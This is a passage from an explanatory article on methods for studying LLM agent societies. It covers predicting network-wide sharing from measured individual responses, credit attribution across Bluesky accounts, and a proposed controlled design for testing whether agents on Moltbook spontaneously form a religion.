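This objection is stronger against claims about mechanism than against claims about cause. If researchers randomly assign runs to have live peers or not, the difference in outcomes measures the effect of live peers, even if nobody can follow the conversations. To explain *how* peers have that effect, researchers need something like $q$, which they can measure in simple cases.

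### Predicting a group from its members

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured how single agents respond to their contacts and used the results to predict the behaviour of whole networks. They told an agent running Mistral 7B, a small open model, that $m$ of the $k$ accounts it followed supported a political post, and asked whether it would share the post. They repeated each question 200 times for each of four posts, with $k$ up to 155, which took about two million queries per post.

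They then ran live networks of 1,000 agents. Some agents shared the post at the start, and every other agent made a decision each time another of its contacts shared it. If $f(j,k)$ is the chance that an agent shares when $j$ of its $k$ contacts have done so, the chance that it has shared by the time $m$ contacts have is

$$F(m,k) = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(1-f(j,k)\bigr).$$

For example, an agent whose chances of sharing are 10%, 20% and 30% at its first three decisions has about a 50% chance of sharing at least once across the three ($1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7$).

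Predictions from these measurements closely matched the live networks, including how many agents had to share a post at the start before it suddenly reached most of the network. But the measurements had to include the number of contacts. The Bass rule would treat an agent the same whether 2 of its 10 contacts had shared a post or 20 of its 100 had, but agents shared at most 1% of the time in the first case and between 20% and 94% of the time in the second, depending on the post.

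When Baumann and Starnini ignored how many contacts each agent had and used an average response, their predictions were off by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points on networks where a few agents have very many contacts. Most agents had three to five contacts, but the average gave each distinct number of contacts the same weight, however many agents had it, so the 11% of agents with ten or more contacts supplied 94% of the weight. Other ways of averaging reduced the error but didn't remove it.

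As Baumann and Starnini point out, these agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so the measurements covered everything they could respond to. This makes the success of the full prediction less surprising. Even so, a post about defunding the police spread slightly earlier than predicted. Agents on Moltbook read whole posts, remember earlier ones and have different personas, so predicting their behaviour would require far more measurements.

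Still, a prediction from measured responses is a useful further baseline alongside the nominal group, which shows what agents do without responding to peers. The prediction shows what should happen if agents respond only to what the researcher measured. If the live group differs from the prediction, either the measurements missed something or the calculation is wrong.

In contrast, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that researchers can't reliably infer collective behaviour from individual agents alone. Part of their evidence is the collective bias in the naming game, which tests of agents with an empty memory had missed. Flint and colleagues also compared their groups with a standard theory in which each agent keeps its initial preference. Even for Phi, the model it fitted best, the theory was badly wrong for five of eleven word pairs. But Flint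 and colleagues' table of responses to every possible history did predict the groups' behaviour, so Lee and colleagues' claim is too strong for agents that researchers have tested in context.

Another approach is to learn the responses from live groups. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) had 9,600 groups of 32 agents discuss mathematics problems or political statements for eight rounds. They fitted a model in which each agent's next opinion depends on its own leaning and on pressure from its neighbours. Given only the starting opinions, the model predicted later ones better than standard alternatives did, even on new questions and new kinds of network. It isn't a no-contact baseline, though, because its data came from agents that were already interacting.

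As with the averaging model in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, good predictions for individuals don't guarantee a good prediction for the group. Suppose one method gets 10 agents out of 100 wrong, five in each direction, and another gets 6 wrong, all in the same direction. The first method predicts individuals less accurately but gets the group's average exactly right. Itkin (2026) reanalysed 9,455 of El and colleagues' groups in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*. Knowing the neighbours' opinions improved predictions of individual agents in all 16 settings, but how much it improved predictions of the group depended on which questions and networks were new.

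### What remains of emergence

In Baumann and Starnini's networks, an agent sees a post only if one of its contacts has shared it. Every share after the initial ones therefore depends on interaction, but the result can still be predicted from individual responses and the network. A group pattern can be emergent in both earlier senses, arising from local interaction and going beyond what agents would do alone, and still be predictable from its members.

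Such a prediction rules out any social force beyond the agents, their responses and their connections. But some properties still belong only to the group. On one type of network, a post reached most agents only if enough of them shared it at the start, and this tipping point ranged from 6% to 21% of agents, depending on the post. No single agent has such a tipping point, although it follows from how individual agents respond.

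A prediction can fail because the researcher left out memory, personas or the wording of posts, so a failure isn't evidence of an extra force. Baumann and Starnini suggest adding such details one at a time until the prediction matches the live group. The details needed for a match would show what the group's behaviour depends on.

### Credit for a million accounts

Shapley's rule can divide credit among accounts as well as causes. A million accounts have too many possible combinations to compute, so *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a continuous version of the rule that Robert Aumann and Shapley published in 1974. This version raises every account's activity together from zero to its recorded level and adds up how much each account contributes along the way.

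The slogan example shows how this works. Let $a$ and $b$ be the levels of live peers and ranking, each from 0 to 1. The formula $5 + 10a + 3b + 22ab$ reproduces the four percentages in the first table. If both levels rise together, then at level $\tau$ live peers add to the total at a rate of $10 + 22\tau$ and ranking at a rate of $3 + 22\tau$. Over the whole rise this gives

$$\int_0^1 (10+22\tau)\,d\tau = 21, \qquad \int_0^1 (3+22\tau)\,d\tau = 14,$$

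the same split as before. The two methods agree for formulas of this kind but not for all formulas.

The study applied the method to two weeks of activity in April 2026 on Bluesky, a social network for people. After removing accounts with bot-like names, it covered 1,671,587 accounts. It recorded each account's followers, its posts on a topic and the replies it received on that topic, then combined the averages into an index of attention to the topic. The table shows how the method divided the credit for one technology topic.

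| Accounts included | Top 1% by followers | Next 9% | Other 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1.67 million | 3.7% | 19.9% | 76.4% |
| 100 from the most visible 5% | 11.3% | 36.7% | 52.0% |
| 100 chosen at random | 0.8% | 9.7% | 89.5% |

In the sample of visible accounts, the two upper groups get 48% of the credit, compared with 24% in the full population. The paper calls this a structurally opposite verdict, though the other 90% still get a narrow majority of the credit on this index. On another index, learned by a neural network, the upper groups did gain the majority, as their share rose from about 20% to 67%.

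The upper groups gain mainly because they are overrepresented in the sample, as the paper acknowledges. About 20 of the 100 visible accounts came from the top 1%, and together they received 11.3% of the credit, so each received less than the sample average. In the full population, each received almost four times the average. The paper also proves that a single correction factor is certain to fix a sample's shares only if the index is a simple average over accounts. Random samples avoid the inflation, but a random sample of 100 accounts usually includes at most one from the top 1%, so it gives that group too little credit.

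The paper also states that a large share is not "a claim of counterfactual causation". The calculation uses everyone's posts and replies as recorded. If a popular account had been absent, other accounts might have posted less, or another might have taken its place. Finding out would require rerunning the population without it. The largest language-model simulation used to test the method had 1,000 agents, and it started from a few model-written personas and messages, then followed fixed rules. On Moltbook, the method could show which accounts accounted for most of the religious talk, but not whether the religion would have spread without them.

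### A study of whether agents form a religion

Zhang and colleagues counted 50 communities about religion on Moltbook. *Let There Be Claws* suggests that the religious language came from templates in the prompts, coordination among agents, or both. To test this, researchers need to settle the design of the test before they see any results. Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues recommend writing down, for each hypothesis, what will change, what will stay the same and which measurements will count as evidence (*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, 2026).

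The researchers must first define what counts as a religion. Each run could have fifty agents that visit a site every four hours for 14 simulated days. A religion has formed if, on at least three days, at least ten agents profess the same belief about something sacred and follow the same practice because of it. The main outcome is the percentage of agents in the largest such following. Solitary agents can also profess beliefs and keep practices, so the same definition applies to nominal groups made up of them. On the last day, every agent is asked in private what, if anything, it holds sacred, to show whether it still professes the belief when no peers are reading.

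"Spontaneously" also needs a definition. It could mean that no instruction, persona or site text suggests a religion, and that nobody prompts an agent during the run. Lee and colleagues make the related argument that agents with little autonomy may form a society of their operators rather than of agents.

The study would have seven conditions.

| Peers | Order of the feed | Instructions and site text |
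|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Random | Neutral |
| Recorded | Most upvoted first | Neutral |
| Live | Random | Neutral |
| Live | Most upvoted first | Neutral |
| Recorded | Most upvoted first | Moltbook's files and OpenClaw's default persona |
| Live | Most upvoted first | Moltbook's files and OpenClaw's default persona |
| Live | Most upvoted first | Neutral, but one agent has orders to promote a religion |

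The first four conditions form a two-by-two design like the one for the slogan. All recorded posts and votes come from agents that worked alone with the same instructions. The last condition is included because *Mind Viruses* (2026) reports that one agent wrote most of the posts about Crustafarianism. The outcome in that condition leaves out the promoter.

Volunteers write a short profile for each agent about its user's work and interests. Each run uses a different set of fifty profiles and keeps that set the same in every condition, so differences between profiles can't explain a difference between conditions. The wording of the neutral instructions should also vary between runs and stay the same across conditions. When Sarangi and colleagues reworded a prompt to give agents different goals, the variety among agents' posts changed more than when they switched from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o.

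The study runs each condition twenty times on each of three models from different companies, for a total of 420 runs and 21,000 agents. If the largest following varies between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error for a single model is about 9 points for a difference between two conditions and 13 points for the joint effect of live peers and ranking. A few pilot runs, left out of the final analysis, would show whether 15 is realistic. If none of the twenty runs in a condition produces a religion, the researchers can be 95% confident that the chance of a run producing one is below 14%.

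The people who code the posts shouldn't know which condition an agent was in. The researchers remove dates and replies, replace account names with random ones, and mix agents from all conditions. Two coders independently decide whether each agent professes a belief and follows a practice. They then sort the beliefs within each group, real or nominal, without knowing which kind of group it is. A third coder settles disagreements. Some posts will still reveal that an agent had live peers, so the coders also guess each agent's condition. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed, and the researchers should rely more on the private answers.

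The researchers also decide in advance what would count against each explanation.

| Source | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Interaction | Followings are as large with recorded peers as with live ones, under both feed orders |
| Model prior | Solitary agents rarely share a belief, and live groups on all three models form religions equally often, with unrelated beliefs |
| Prompts and site text | Followings are as large with neutral text as with Moltbook's files and the default persona |
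| Operator | Followings are as large without a promoter as with one |
| Platform design | Followings are as large in random order as with popularity ranking, with and without live peers |
| Chance | Nearly all live runs produce a religion, or nearly none do |

Two conditions may differ even when the difference between them isn't statistically significant, because the study may have been too small to detect it. "As large" should mean that the whole 95% interval for the difference lies within, say, 10 points of zero. One model with twenty runs per condition would rarely give an interval that narrow, but the three models together could.

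Several explanations can be correct at once. If the results look like those for the slogan, the researchers should report all four averages and the joint effect, and label any Shapley split as a convention. Religions that form only when Moltbook's text or a promoter is present aren't spontaneous, even if interaction then spreads them. If the same belief appears in many separate live runs, its content probably comes from the model or something else the runs share, even if the belief becomes a religion only among live peers.

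### Which baselines a claim needs

Most claims need fewer conditions than this.

| Claim | Smallest set of baselines |
|---|---|
| "Agents often post about religion" | None, but people should check a sample of the posts that a keyword search finds |
| "Agents do this more than people" | Human groups on a matched site |
| "Nobody told them to" | Neutral instructions, and logs of everything operators did |
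| "Interaction caused it" | The same agents without live peers, in repeated runs |
| "Agents responded to one another, not just to what they read" | A recorded feed and a live one, in repeated runs |
| "Interaction changes agents more than people" | Agents and people, each with and without live peers |
| "These accounts coordinate" | Shuffled data that keep each account's schedule, and a check for a shared operator |
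| "The ranking made it popular" | The same agents with a different feed order, in repeated runs |
| "It was bound to happen" | Repeated runs from the same start |
| "The two causes reinforce each other" | All four combinations of the two causes, in repeated runs |
| "The group does something its members can't explain" | A prediction from responses measured in context, compared with live groups |

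News reports and papers often make several of these claims in one sentence. To support "AI agents spontaneously founded a religion together, just as people do", a study needs neutral instructions and operator logs for "spontaneously", a comparison with agents that have no live peers for "together", and a comparison with human groups for "just as people do".
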